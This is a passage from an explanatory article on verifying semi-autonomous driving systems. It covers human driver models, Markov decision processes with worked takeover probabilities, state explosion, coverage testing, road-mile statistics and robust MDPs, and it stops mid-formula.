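# Modelling uncertain environments and human behaviour to verify semi-autonomous systems

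## The system, its environment and the person in the loop

In a semi-autonomous system, automation and a person each control part of a task or take turns controlling it. The examples in *VeHICaL Overview* (Seshia, 2018) are driver assistance in cars, fly-by-wire cockpits, robotic surgery and drones with human operators. Engineers also call these systems human cyber-physical systems, where "cyber-physical" means that software controls a physical machine. Caltech's research project description, *VeHICaL*, defines them as cyber-physical systems that work together with human operators.

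Formal verification uses mathematical or algorithmic proof to check that a model of a system meets a precise requirement. Designers of integrated circuits use it routinely, and it has exposed many bugs and security holes in software. Semi-autonomous systems are harder to verify because their correct behaviour depends partly on what a person does, and a driver, unlike a circuit, has no design from which to build a model.

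### Three inputs and an answer

A verification tool takes three inputs, written as S, E and Φ (phi) in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017). S is a model of the system. E is a model of its environment, meaning everything outside the automation that can affect it, including people. Φ is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must always, never or eventually do. The tool reports whether S satisfies Φ in environment E. If it finds that S does not, it usually also returns a counterexample, a run of the model that violates Φ.

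One example is a car that brakes and keeps its lane by itself, with a driver who may be distracted. S covers the car's sensors, software and mechanics, and E covers the road, the other vehicles, the pedestrians and the driver. Φ can be a requirement that Seshia and colleagues discuss: while moving, the car keeps a minimum distance from every other object. In a possible counterexample, the vehicle ahead brakes hard while low sun hides it from the camera for a second and the driver is looking at a phone, and the gap falls below the minimum. An engineer has to decide whether this could happen on a real road. If it could, the car needs changing; otherwise, the counterexample is spurious and the fault lies in E.

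A yes covers every run that the models allow, which no programme of test drives can do. But Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, point out that provable guarantees apply to the model, not the actual system. If E contains no driver who falls asleep, the proof does not cover sleeping drivers. Seshia and colleagues also class some simulation-based searches for violations of a formal specification as formal verification. Such a search can produce a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove that the system meets the specification.

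### Where the person stands

The driver in the example shares control when the car regulates its speed and she steers, because she and the software are both commanding the car at the same time. Once the car also keeps its lane, she supervises, watching and stepping in if something goes wrong. Seshia's diagram of such a system shows a human operator, an autonomous controller and a "mixed-initiative supervisor" that mediates between them.

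A drone's operator may sit far from the aircraft, and driverless cars sometimes need remote help. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, issued guidance on training and assessing remote assistants for such cars, including the design of their interfaces and the well-being of the staff (AVSC, 2026). A remote assistant knows the scene only through what the vehicle sends, so a model of the assistant has to include the interface.

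The car also meets pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers on the road. These people have not been trained to deal with this particular car and may not know that it is driving itself, but their actions still affect whether it keeps its distance.

Seshia and colleagues allow the driver to be modelled as part of either the system, S, or the environment, E, and the choice is partly a matter of convenience. The earlier *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2013) studied driver fatigue using a model of behaviour alongside its models of the system and the environment. In either case, the verifier needs a human model, the part of the description that specifies what a person may do or how likely each action is.

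### Levels of driving automation

For cars, the common vocabulary for dividing the work comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels:

| Level | Name |
|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation |
| 1 | Driver Assistance |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation |
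| 4 | High Driving Automation |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation |

A level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so a single trip can involve several. It describes the role the design assigns to the person, regardless of what the person does. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is neglecting the role of driver but still has it. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation under this scheme because it intervenes only for a moment. The car in the example is Level 2 because it brakes and steers for long stretches. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an educational handout on the SAE scale, illustrates that level with lane centring and adaptive cruise control working together.

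At Level 2 the person is driving the whole time and must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the person is not driving while the feature is on, but must drive when the feature requests it. If nobody responds, what happens next depends on the design. ISO/SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives stopping in lane as one possible fallback. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving*, an industry document, warns that after a mechanical failure the driver of a Level 3 car may have to take over without a request.

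Level 2 and Level 3 therefore need different human models. The Level 2 model must describe how well someone supervises a machine that mostly works. The Level 3 model must describe the takeover time, which is how long someone who was allowed to look away needs to take control. Modelling the supervising driver is currently more pressing commercially. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in the updated 7 Series and forecasts that Mercedes-Benz will drop its own from two updated models, while advanced Level 2 systems spread. Liability is a large part of the reason, because it falls on the manufacturer at Level 3 but stays with the driver at Level 2.

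### States, choices and probabilities

Modelling a driver in E means listing the states that matter and the transitions between them. Suppose that the example car can sound a takeover request and that its driver has three states: *distracted*, *watching* the road, and *in control*. Each time step is one second.

The most cautious model lists what the driver may do next without assigning probabilities. From the *distracted* state, the driver may stay distracted, look up, or take control. This is called nondeterministic choice, and Wongpiromsarn and colleagues recommend it for uncertainty that arises from choices of the environment that the system cannot control.

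Requirements on such a model are usually written in temporal logic, a language for statements about what is true over time. It starts from plain propositions that are true or false in each state, such as "the request is sounding" or "the driver is in control", and adds operators, among them G for "always" and F for "eventually". For example:

G (request → F control)

The formula means that whenever the takeover request is sounding, the driver is in control at that moment or a later one. The cautious model violates this formula because it allows a counterexample in which the driver hears the request and stays distracted forever.

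A Markov chain replaces the open choice with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions. In each state, something picks an action, which sets the probabilities of the next state. In the example, the car chooses whether to sound the request or stay silent. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Driver now | Car's action | Next: distracted | Next: watching | Next: in control |
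|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted | request | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Watching | request | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Distracted | silent | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Watching | silent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| In control | either | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the car sounds the request every second, only the request rows and the last row matter, and the model is a Markov chain. In that chain the driver takes control eventually with probability 1. This is weaker comfort than it sounds, because a takeover after ten minutes would also count. A more useful requirement has a deadline and a probability:

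P≥0.9 [F≤4 control]

Read aloud: the probability that the driver is in control within four steps is at least 0.9.

The check works backwards from the deadline. With one second left, a watching driver takes control with probability 0.8 and a distracted one with probability 0.1. With two seconds left, a watching driver's probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. A distracted driver can take control at once (0.1), look up first and then take control (0.5 × 0.8), or stay distracted for a second and then take control (0.4 × 0.1), which adds up to 0.54. Repeating the calculation gives a distracted driver a probability of 0.796 with three seconds left and 0.914 with four, so the requirement holds with a four-second deadline but not with a three-second one.

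Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define an MDP as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, a function that gives each state and available action a probability distribution over next states, and labels showing which propositions are true in each state. A strategy is a rule for picking actions. Once the strategy is fixed, the only uncertainty left is probabilistic, so the calculation above applies.

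An MDP can be used for verification or controller synthesis. Verification checks whether the requirement holds under every strategy. In the example it does not, because a car that always stays silent never gets its driver back. Controller synthesis looks for one strategy that satisfies the requirement, such as always sounding the request. Synthesis suits choices that the designer controls. If someone else makes the choice, such as a driver ahead who may or may not brake, the car has to cope with every option, so verification is appropriate. The field has shifted towards synthesis. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method from checking randomised algorithms in the 1980s to designing controllers for robots that work among people.

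Because only the present state counts, the table has the same entries for a driver who has been distracted for one second and a driver who has been distracted for five minutes. A modeller who thinks these drivers differ has to split the state in two and find numbers for each new state.

### The problem of modelling the environment

In *Formal methods for semi-autonomous driving*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2015) surveyed the difficulties of specifying, designing and verifying such systems. They extended the argument to artificial intelligence in general in a July 2016 white paper, which they revised in October 2017, and restated it in 2022. The first challenge on their list is environment modelling, which involves three difficulties: uncertainty, unknown variables and human behaviour.

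Uncertainty is not new to verification. Engineers who verify device drivers, or the protocols that keep a computer's memory caches consistent, seldom know exactly how the environment will behave, so they use an over-approximation, a model that allows every real behaviour and some impossible ones. A driver that is correct in this model is also correct in reality. Seshia and colleagues expect this approach to fail for a car in rush-hour traffic, because the model would produce so many spurious counterexamples that the results would be useless. If every other vehicle can do anything at any moment, some run ends in a crash whatever the car does.

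Probabilities reduce the absurd cases, but the answer then depends on the values used. If a distracted driver who hears the request looks up with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, and stays distracted with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, the chance of a takeover within four seconds falls from 0.914 to 0.856, and the answer changes from yes to no. Few experiments on drivers could distinguish those two sets of figures with confidence. Seshia and colleagues therefore want the model itself to represent uncertainty about learned probabilities, as convex MDPs do, where a transition probability can be a range instead of a single value.

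Unknown variables pose an earlier problem, because the modeller has not yet identified what to assign numbers to. Everything that affects a device driver comes through a well-defined interface. For a car in a city, it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that matter, let alone all the ways they can behave. A child in the back seat or a bad night's sleep can change what the person driving does next, and the three-state model includes neither. One response that Seshia and colleagues propose is to work out which assumptions about its environment the car relies on, so that it can monitor them as it drives.

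Human behaviour is hard to model because it varies from person to person and from hour to hour. Researchers have modelled drivers and operators as nondeterministic or random processes, but Seshia and colleagues note that such models still have to deal with this variability. The alternative is to learn the model from data. They give the example of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain people's observed behaviour. The learned model depends on the amount and quality of the data, and on which features of the situation a designer specified by hand beforehand. If the designer left out the phone in the driver's hand, the model cannot directly represent its effect. Seshia and colleagues therefore also ask for guarantees on how accurately the human model predicts and on whether learning converges as the data grow.

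## Why the possible situations cannot all be checked

Even with an accurate human model, a verifier would have to examine every situation the model allows, and there are far too many.

### Counting the situations

A description of one moment in the example car's journey might use twenty factors, such as the rain, the height of the sun, the grip of the road, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the driver's state. If each factor can take five values and any combination can occur, there are 5^20 static situations, or about 9.5 × 10^13. A computer that simulated a million of them a second would need three years to check them all, and a hundred such computers would need eleven days. Checking every static situation is therefore possible, though it takes a lot of computing.

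The number of possible situations grows further because traffic moves. If three other road users each choose among five manoeuvres (carry on, brake, speed up, move left or move right) at ten moments, they make thirty choices between them, which multiplies the total by 5^30.

| Cases | Number | Time at a million simulations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Static situations, 5^20 | 9.5 × 10^13 | 3 years |
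| Manoeuvre sequences from one static situation, 5^30 | 9.3 × 10^20 | 30 million years |
| Every sequence from every static situation, 5^50 | 8.9 × 10^34 | 2.8 × 10^21 years |

The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Faster computers barely help, because a computer five times as fast can handle only one more factor with five values in the same time. The count is also low, because ten moments cover only ten seconds of driving if people choose once a second, and five values are very few for the speed of a car.

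### State explosion

A model checker, the program that verifies a finite model, reduces this count. Many sequences of manoeuvres lead to the same positions and speeds, and the checker needs to examine each such state only once. The calculation of the driver's takeover probability worked this way, using three numbers for each second instead of a list of everything the driver might do.

The number of states also grows quickly. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the modeller divides them into cells. Suppose that four quantities describe a vehicle (its position along the road, its position across it, its speed and its heading) and that each has 100 cells. One vehicle then has 10^8 states, and the car and three others together have 10^32. The number of states rises exponentially with the number of quantities in the model, which computer scientists call state explosion. Halving the width of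 every cell multiplies the total by 2^16, or 65,536, because the four vehicles have sixteen quantities between them.

Wide cells, on the other hand, produce spurious counterexamples. If a 300-metre stretch of road is divided into 100 cells, each cell is three metres long and can contain both a safe gap and an unsafe one. To keep the model an over-approximation, the verifier has to treat the whole cell as unsafe, even where the gap is safe.

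Symbolic algorithms reduce the state explosion by handling whole sets of states at once. They store a formula such as "the gap is under 10 metres and the car is closing at more than 5 metres a second", which stands for every state that fits it. The algorithm then computes a formula for all the states that can lead to these in one step, then in two steps, and so on until no new states appear. For continuous motion, a similar method applies the equations of motion to an entire box of positions and speeds at once. The amount of computation then depends on how complicated the formula or the box is, and a short formula can describe an enormous number of states.

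This works well as long as the sets keep a simple shape. But each time another road user chooses among five manoeuvres, the box splits into five, so thirty choices again produce 5^30 boxes. The algorithm can merge them into one larger box, but that box also contains states that no real vehicle could reach, so spurious counterexamples return. No known algorithm avoids exponential growth in every case.

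### Covering pairs and triples of values

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of values of any two or three factors, instead of every complete situation. Twenty factors with five values each form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 4,750 combinations to cover. The test set can be small because a single test covers 190 of them, one for each pair.

Fifty tests are enough to include every pair of values for any two factors. Each factor's values are numbered from 0 to 4, and the factors are arranged in a grid of five rows and four columns. In the first 25 tests, a and b take every combination of the numbers 0 to 4. Every factor in the top row has the value a, and those in successive rows below have the values a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, each replaced by its remainder after division by 5. The values in any two rows determine a and b, so these 25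 tests include every pair of values for factors in different rows. Another 25 tests assign values by column in the same way. Any two factors differ in row or column, so the 50 tests cover every pair. At least 25 tests are needed, because two factors alone have 25 possible pairs of values.

Triples take more work, since there are 1,140 triples of factors with 125 combinations each, or 142,500 combinations in all. A random test covers any given combination with probability 1/125, so some test always covers at least 1/125 of the combinations still missing. Choosing such a test each time covers every combination in at most 1,478 tests, which even a slow and detailed simulator can run.

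If the simulator is accurate and repeatable, the pairwise set exposes every failure that two values cause regardless of the other eighteen factors. It may miss the earlier counterexample of hard braking, low sun and a driver looking at a phone, because that crash needs three values together and the 50 tests contain at most 50 of the 125 combinations of those three factors. The triples set contains that combination, but if the crash also needs a wet road, the set may not include all four values together.

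The thirty manoeuvre choices can count as factors too, and covering their pairs takes only 25 more tests. But the resulting tests are scripts that fix in advance what each road user will do, whereas a real driver who sees the car hesitate may decide to go first.

### Measuring coverage of the operational design domain

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and traffic, in which its designers intend it to work. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage as how fully a dataset includes all the conditions, behaviours and hazards possible in that domain. Since nobody can list all of these, researchers use a shorter list, and a coverage percentage applies only to that list.

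Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) write in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* that developers mostly argue coverage for one factor at a time, or for two or three factors together.

In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) claim to cover 100% of their parameter space, the highest recent figure, against 1% or less for traditional methods. They simulated a car swerving to avoid a collision at a T-junction, in 1,880 runs that varied its speed, the time to collision and the road's friction. Steering avoided the collision in 81% of cases, and the mean residual impact speed was 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. The 100% coverage applies only to these three parameters at one kind of junction, with about twelve values for each parameter. Covering twenty parameters at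 the same resolution would take 12^20 runs, or about 120 million years at a million runs a second.

Yildiz and colleagues at Stanford University and the driverless-vehicle company Nuro instead measure the coverage of real driving. Their list has 95 types of conflict from a large American study of human drivers, including 17 kinds of rear-end conflict. People watch clips of about ten seconds and mark which types occur in each. The researchers use these labels to train a large vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text, which then labels many more clips. Finally, they train a much smaller model to reproduce the large model's labels from data that the car's perception software has already computed, which makes it practical to check a whole fleet's recordings.

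The output shows a developer which of the 95 types are missing from the recordings. A type that is present may still have occurred only once, in daylight, with an attentive driver. Yildiz and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the vision-language model's labels also pass into the small model. The list comes from conflicts involving human drivers, so it may omit mistakes that only software makes.

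Mühlenstädt and Bause represent each traffic scene as a graph whose nodes are road users and whose links record who is leading, following, beside or facing whom. By default, the graph links a car to a vehicle up to 100 metres ahead and to one in a neighbouring lane up to 50 metres away. A program then searches recorded and simulated scenes for small graphs that represent typical situations, such as two cars in one lane with a third alongside. This method handles any number of vehicles without a new list of parameters for each number. The standard nodes store a road user's type, lane, position and speed, but nothing about attention. Unless users add an attribute for it, two scenes that differ only in whether a driver is distracted count as the same.

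### Searching for critical cases

Most driving is uneventful, so tests that cover the ODD evenly spend most of their time on situations that almost any car would handle. Search methods look for difficult situations by adjusting the positions, speeds and behaviour of other road users to bring the car closer to a collision. They then continue from whichever test came closest.

Franco-Vivo (2025), in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, tried this with simulated pedestrians on a straight, 99-metre stretch of two-lane road. Some stepped out at random, some stepped out when the car came near, and others planned a path close to the car that avoided long periods on the road and frequent changes of direction. Each test had between one and five pedestrians, and each combination was run five times, with 100 tests per run. A test counted as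 interesting if a pedestrian entered the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. Franco-Vivo claims twice as many effective tests as a pseudo-random approach. With few pedestrians, however, the search for dangerous cases reduced coverage. Each test stopped as soon as it became interesting, so the more capable pedestrians covered a smaller share of the possible situations.

When a search finds no failure, testers would like to conclude that a car able to pass the hardest test would also pass easier ones. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call an autopilot "rational" if this holds. They call it "determinate" if passing a manoeuvre from one state implies passing it from every intermediate state. For example, a determinate car that merges safely from 60 metres back would also merge safely if the test began with the car halfway there. They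 tested eight open autopilots, and most lacked these properties. For an autopilot that lacks them, passing with a gap of 20 metres is no evidence that it would pass with a gap of 30, so testers lose their reason for concentrating on critical cases.

A search for critical cases can also produce tests that a car cannot physically pass. A car travelling at 20 metres a second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If a simulated pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, with no room to swerve, every such car fails. Li and colleagues call this a false rejection and find that most critical-case methods allow it, because they ignore what the vehicle can physically do. The opposite error, a false acceptance, is to pass a car that drives badly. For example, a car that passes a green light without changing speed may be driving well or may be ignoring the light.

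To keep their tests fair, Li and colleagues assume that everyone else on the road obeys the traffic rules. This is a sensible way to compare autopilots, but it excludes drivers who run red lights, and such drivers are one of the main reasons to model human behaviour.

### Counting road miles instead

Testing vehicles on public roads does not require anyone to list the situations in advance. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of injuries and deaths.

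The lower end follows from the rule of three. Suppose that each mile brings a death with probability p, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a fleet needs a clean record so long that vehicles with rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of achieving it:

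e^(−pn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

The RAND study used a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10^−8 gives 275 million miles, the figure that *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports from the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

This holds only if nobody dies. With one death, the same reasoning requires 4.74/p, or 435 million miles. Estimating the rate itself to within 20% at 95% confidence takes many more miles. The relative standard error of a count of k events is roughly 1/√k, so this precision requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the benchmark rate.

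When the report appeared, Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had reached 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is just short of the RAND figure and above the 250 million miles that the rule of three gives for the 2024 American rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. Neither comparison proves anything about the death rate if Waymo's miles included a fatal crash. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to separate fatal crashes from the rest of its statistics, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*.

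Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to measure more common kinds of harm. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its human benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These are Waymo's own calculations, but an independent study of a smaller sample found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The results varied by city, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate of police-reportable crashes was 4% higher than for human drivers. The institute could not repeat the analysis for other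 companies because they do not have to disclose their mileage.

These results apply to one fleet on the roads where it drove, and Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега, reported that California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 after three of them entered an active construction zone. The larger gap for semi-autonomous systems is that nobody sat at the wheel during those 271.3 million miles, so they provide no evidence about how well a driver supervises a car or takes over from it.

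Some engineers want a failure rate far below the death rate from human driving. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, asks for failure rates on the order of 10^−8 per hour in safety-critical tasks and considers this impossible with current AI components. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 300 million hours of driving without a failure. A fleet of 4,000 cars driving nonstop would need eight and a half years, and any change to the software could alter the failure rate, so the hours already driven might no longer count.

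### Making rare events common

Simulation can cut these numbers through importance sampling, which makes rare events more frequent and then corrects the results for the change. Suppose, for illustration, that the vehicle ahead brakes hard in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car under test crashes in one out of 100 of those cases and never otherwise. The crash probability is then one in a million, and ordinary simulation needs about 100 million runs to produce 100 crashes.

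Now let the simulated vehicle brake hard in half of all runs. Among 20,000 runs, 10,000 include hard braking and about 100 end in a crash. Each crash receives a weight equal to its real probability divided by its simulated one, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is

100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001

This is the correct answer, and it took 5,000 times fewer runs. The method also reduces the problem of false rejection, because a crash that no car could have avoided still counts, but only as often as it would happen in reality.

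The estimate is exact on average if the altered simulation can still produce every kind of crash and the weights are right. The weights come from a probability distribution over the ODD. If drivers brake hard three times in 10,000 encounters rather than once, as assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and further simulation will never reveal the error.

In real traffic, it is hard to decide which events to make more frequent. A crash may require several drivers to act in a particular way over several seconds, and increasing all their unusual actions at once mostly produces chaos. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun, Yan and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles, by trial and error, to choose when to make a dangerous manoeuvre and which one to make. Almost every moment of driving is harmless, so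 ordinary training data contained too little to learn from. The researchers removed the harmless states from the Markov decision process and joined the critical ones together. They tested a real automated car on physical tracks, with simulated traffic added around it, and reported evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The crash rates remained unbiased relative to the model of normal driving used to calculate the weights.

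In a 2024 *Nature Communications* article, Liu and Feng called the wider difficulty the "curse of rarity". Safety-critical events are rare in a space with very many variables, so learning methods get too few examples of them. Franco-Vivo's 2025 study also uses pedestrians that seek out dangerous moments, but it counts interesting tests whether or not the car passes them, so it yields no crash rate. The findings of Li and colleagues also make a sound estimate harder. If an autopilot can fail an easy test after passing a hard one, some of its crashes happen in harmless-looking states that an accelerated method leaves out or seldom samples.

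### Variables on nobody's list

Every calculation so far, except the one for road miles, starts from a list of factors. Suppose a twenty-first factor matters, such as how long the driver has owned the car, and every simulation assumes a new owner. The car could pass all 9.5 × 10^13 static situations and still be unsafe with a driver who has grown used to it. Although Arab and colleagues report 100% coverage, they accept that engineers cannot identify every hazardous state in advance, and they expect the set to grow as new ones are discovered.

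A crash on 8 May 2026 shows how easily a list can omit something. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news article based on the company's filing with the American road safety regulator, describes police officers directing traffic by hand at an intersection. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and crashed. Waymo updated the software and recalled 4,488 vehicles.

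Police officers and hand signals are familiar factors, but tests both with and without an officer in view could still have missed this crash, which depended on whether an officer now out of view had earlier told the car to stop. Engineers can now add that variable. Driving on real roads exposes the car to such variables without anyone having to think of them, but only as often as they occur, and sometimes the result is a crash. For variables that nobody has noticed yet, the remaining defence is to monitor assumptions, as Seshia and colleagues propose.

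## Formal models of an uncertain environment

An environment model can list only the actions other people might take, or it can also give the probability of each one. A more specific model lets the verifier produce a more precise answer, but that answer depends more on facts that somebody had to measure, estimate or guess.

### Everything physically possible

The model with the fewest assumptions lets every other road user do anything physically possible. For each vehicle, the verifier computes a reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in after a given time. If a vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second can brake or accelerate at up to 8 metres per second squared, its possible positions cover an 8-metre stretch of road after one second and a 32-metre stretch after two. If the example car's path stays clear of all these sets, no behaviour within the physical limits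 can cause a collision. This guarantee is very strong because it doesn't depend on statistics about drivers.

On an ordinary road, the verifier can hardly ever guarantee that the car will keep its minimum distance whatever other drivers do. Suppose the car meets an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road with no room to swerve, and both travel at 20 metres a second. The other driver needs to move two metres sideways to block the car's path, which takes 0.9 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop, and the other vehicle covers 50 metres in that time. If the gap is between about 33 and 75 metres, the other driver can therefore hit the car before it stops, even if the car brakes at once. Every oncoming vehicle passes through that range, so the car can guarantee its minimum distance only by stopping well before each one arrives.

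This counterexample is physically possible, but it is spurious for nearly all real drivers, because a driver who is awake and sober does not swerve into oncoming traffic. The verifier also rejects good and bad cars alike, so the engineer learns nothing from the result. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the difficulty of verifying systems that contain machine learning to this goal of proving the whole system correct at once for all possible environments. Engineers can shrink the reachable sets by assuming, for example, that other drivers stay in their lanes, but the resulting proof then covers only drivers who do.

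### A single probability for each transition

A Markov chain includes the possibility that a driver swerves, but gives that action a probability. For example, a chain might have two states, *safe* and *unsafe*, where *unsafe* means that the gap to another vehicle has fallen below the minimum. If each step from *safe* leads to *unsafe* with probability 0.10, the chance of staying safe for five steps is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the risk of becoming unsafe within five steps is about 0.41. This meets a requirement that allows a risk of at most 0.5.

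Verification with an over-approximation can raise a false alarm, but it never wrongly concludes that the system meets its requirement. With a Markov chain, both errors are possible if the probability of 0.10 is wrong. A single crash does not violate a limit on risk, so a counterexample for the Markov chain is a set of runs whose total probability exceeds that limit.

A Markov decision process (MDP) combines nondeterministic choices with probabilistic outcomes. If the verifier shows that a property holds under every strategy, the result covers all the choices that the model leaves open, but it still depends on the probabilities assigned to the outcomes of each choice.

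### A range for each probability

A convex Markov chain replaces each exact set of probabilities with a convex set of candidates. Convex means that any mixture of two candidates is also a candidate. The simplest convex set is a range. Suppose that the modeller knows only that the probability of an unsafe step lies between 0.05 and 0.15. The five-step risk then lies between 1 − 0.95^5 and 1 − 0.85^5:

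| Probability of an unsafe step | Risk over five steps |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.15 | 0.56 |

With a limit of 0.5, the verifier now has to return no because 0.15 is possible and breaks the limit, even though 0.05 and 0.10 both satisfy it. If the limit were 0.6, the yes would hold for every value in the range, and if it were 0.2, every value would fail. For limits between 0.23 and 0.56, an engineer should read the no as "not known yet" and collect more data. About 140 independent observations would give a range of roughly 0.05 either side of 0.10 at 95% confidence. To meet the limit of 0.5, the step probability must be at most 0.129. Showing this at the same confidence would take about 400 observations if the observed frequency stayed at 0.10.

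For larger models, the verifier computes the worst case backwards from the deadline. Let V_k(s) be the greatest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps from state s. V_k is always 1 in an unsafe state, and V_0 is 0 in every other state. For every other state:

V_{k+1}(s) = max over actions a, max over p in P(s, a), of Σ p(s′) V_k(s′)

Here P(s, a) is the set of candidate probability distributions for state s and action a, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. The two-state example has only one action, and the worst candidate is always 0.15. The values are 0.15, then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.28, then 0.39, 0.48 and 0.56.

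This version is for verification. For controller synthesis, the first "max" becomes "min". *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey of MDPs with uncertain probabilities, describes synthesis as a game between an agent that picks actions and an opponent, called nature, that picks the probabilities.

### Whether nature may choose again at each step

The range from 0.05 to 0.15 can mean that one driver's probability is constant but unknown, in which case nature picks a value once. It can also mean that the probability varies within the range as the driver tires and the traffic changes, in which case nature picks a new value at every step.

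In the five-step example this makes no difference, because 0.15 is the worst value at every step. It matters when the danger depends on a sequence of different actions. Suppose a car hands over control as soon as it senses hands on the wheel, and the danger is that the driver holds the wheel for one second and lets go in the next. Each second, the driver's hands are on the wheel with a probability p between 0.2 and 0.8. If p is constant, the risk is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If nature can choose p again each second, it picks 0.8 for the first second and 0.2 for the next, and the risk rises to 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64.

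Letting nature choose again at each step is therefore the cautious option. Because it includes every constant driver, a requirement verified this way holds for all of them, but a reported violation may depend on a driver whose habits reverse within a second. Fixing p once can miss violations, because a driver whose attention drifts can break a requirement that every constant driver satisfies. Suilen and colleagues report that the two readings give the same worst case for some long-run objectives, provided that each state and action has its own independent set of probabilities. With a deadline, the worst cases can differ because nature's worst choice may depend on how many steps remain.

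### Intervals and likelihood sets

The takeover model has three possible next states, so its uncertainty sets are more complex. In the original table, a distracted driver who hears the request stays distracted with probability 0.4, looks up with probability 0.5 and takes control with probability 0.1. Suppose these probabilities are known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.05 and 0.15 respectively, and must still add up to 1.

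Suilen and colleagues describe a quick way of finding the worst candidate. The verifier gives each next state its minimum probability, which uses up 0.75. It then hands out the remaining 0.25, starting with the next state that is worst for the requirement. Staying distracted is worst, so its probability rises to its maximum of 0.5. Looking up gets the last 0.05, which makes 0.45, and taking control stays at 0.05. If the other rows of the table are exact, the chance of a takeover falls as follows:

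| Deadline | Exact probabilities | Worst case within the ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 2 seconds | 0.540 | 0.435 |
| 3 seconds | 0.796 | 0.700 |
| 4 seconds | 0.914 | 0.846 |
| 5 seconds | 0.965 | 0.922 |

The requirement that a takeover occur with probability 0.9 no longer holds at four seconds. It holds for every candidate at five seconds, so a designer who can allow one more second does not need better data.

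Separate ranges ignore the fact that one experiment produced all three numbers. A likelihood set keeps them together. If researchers observe next state s′ a total of h(s′) times, the set contains every distribution f for which

Σ h(s′) log f(s′) ≥ β

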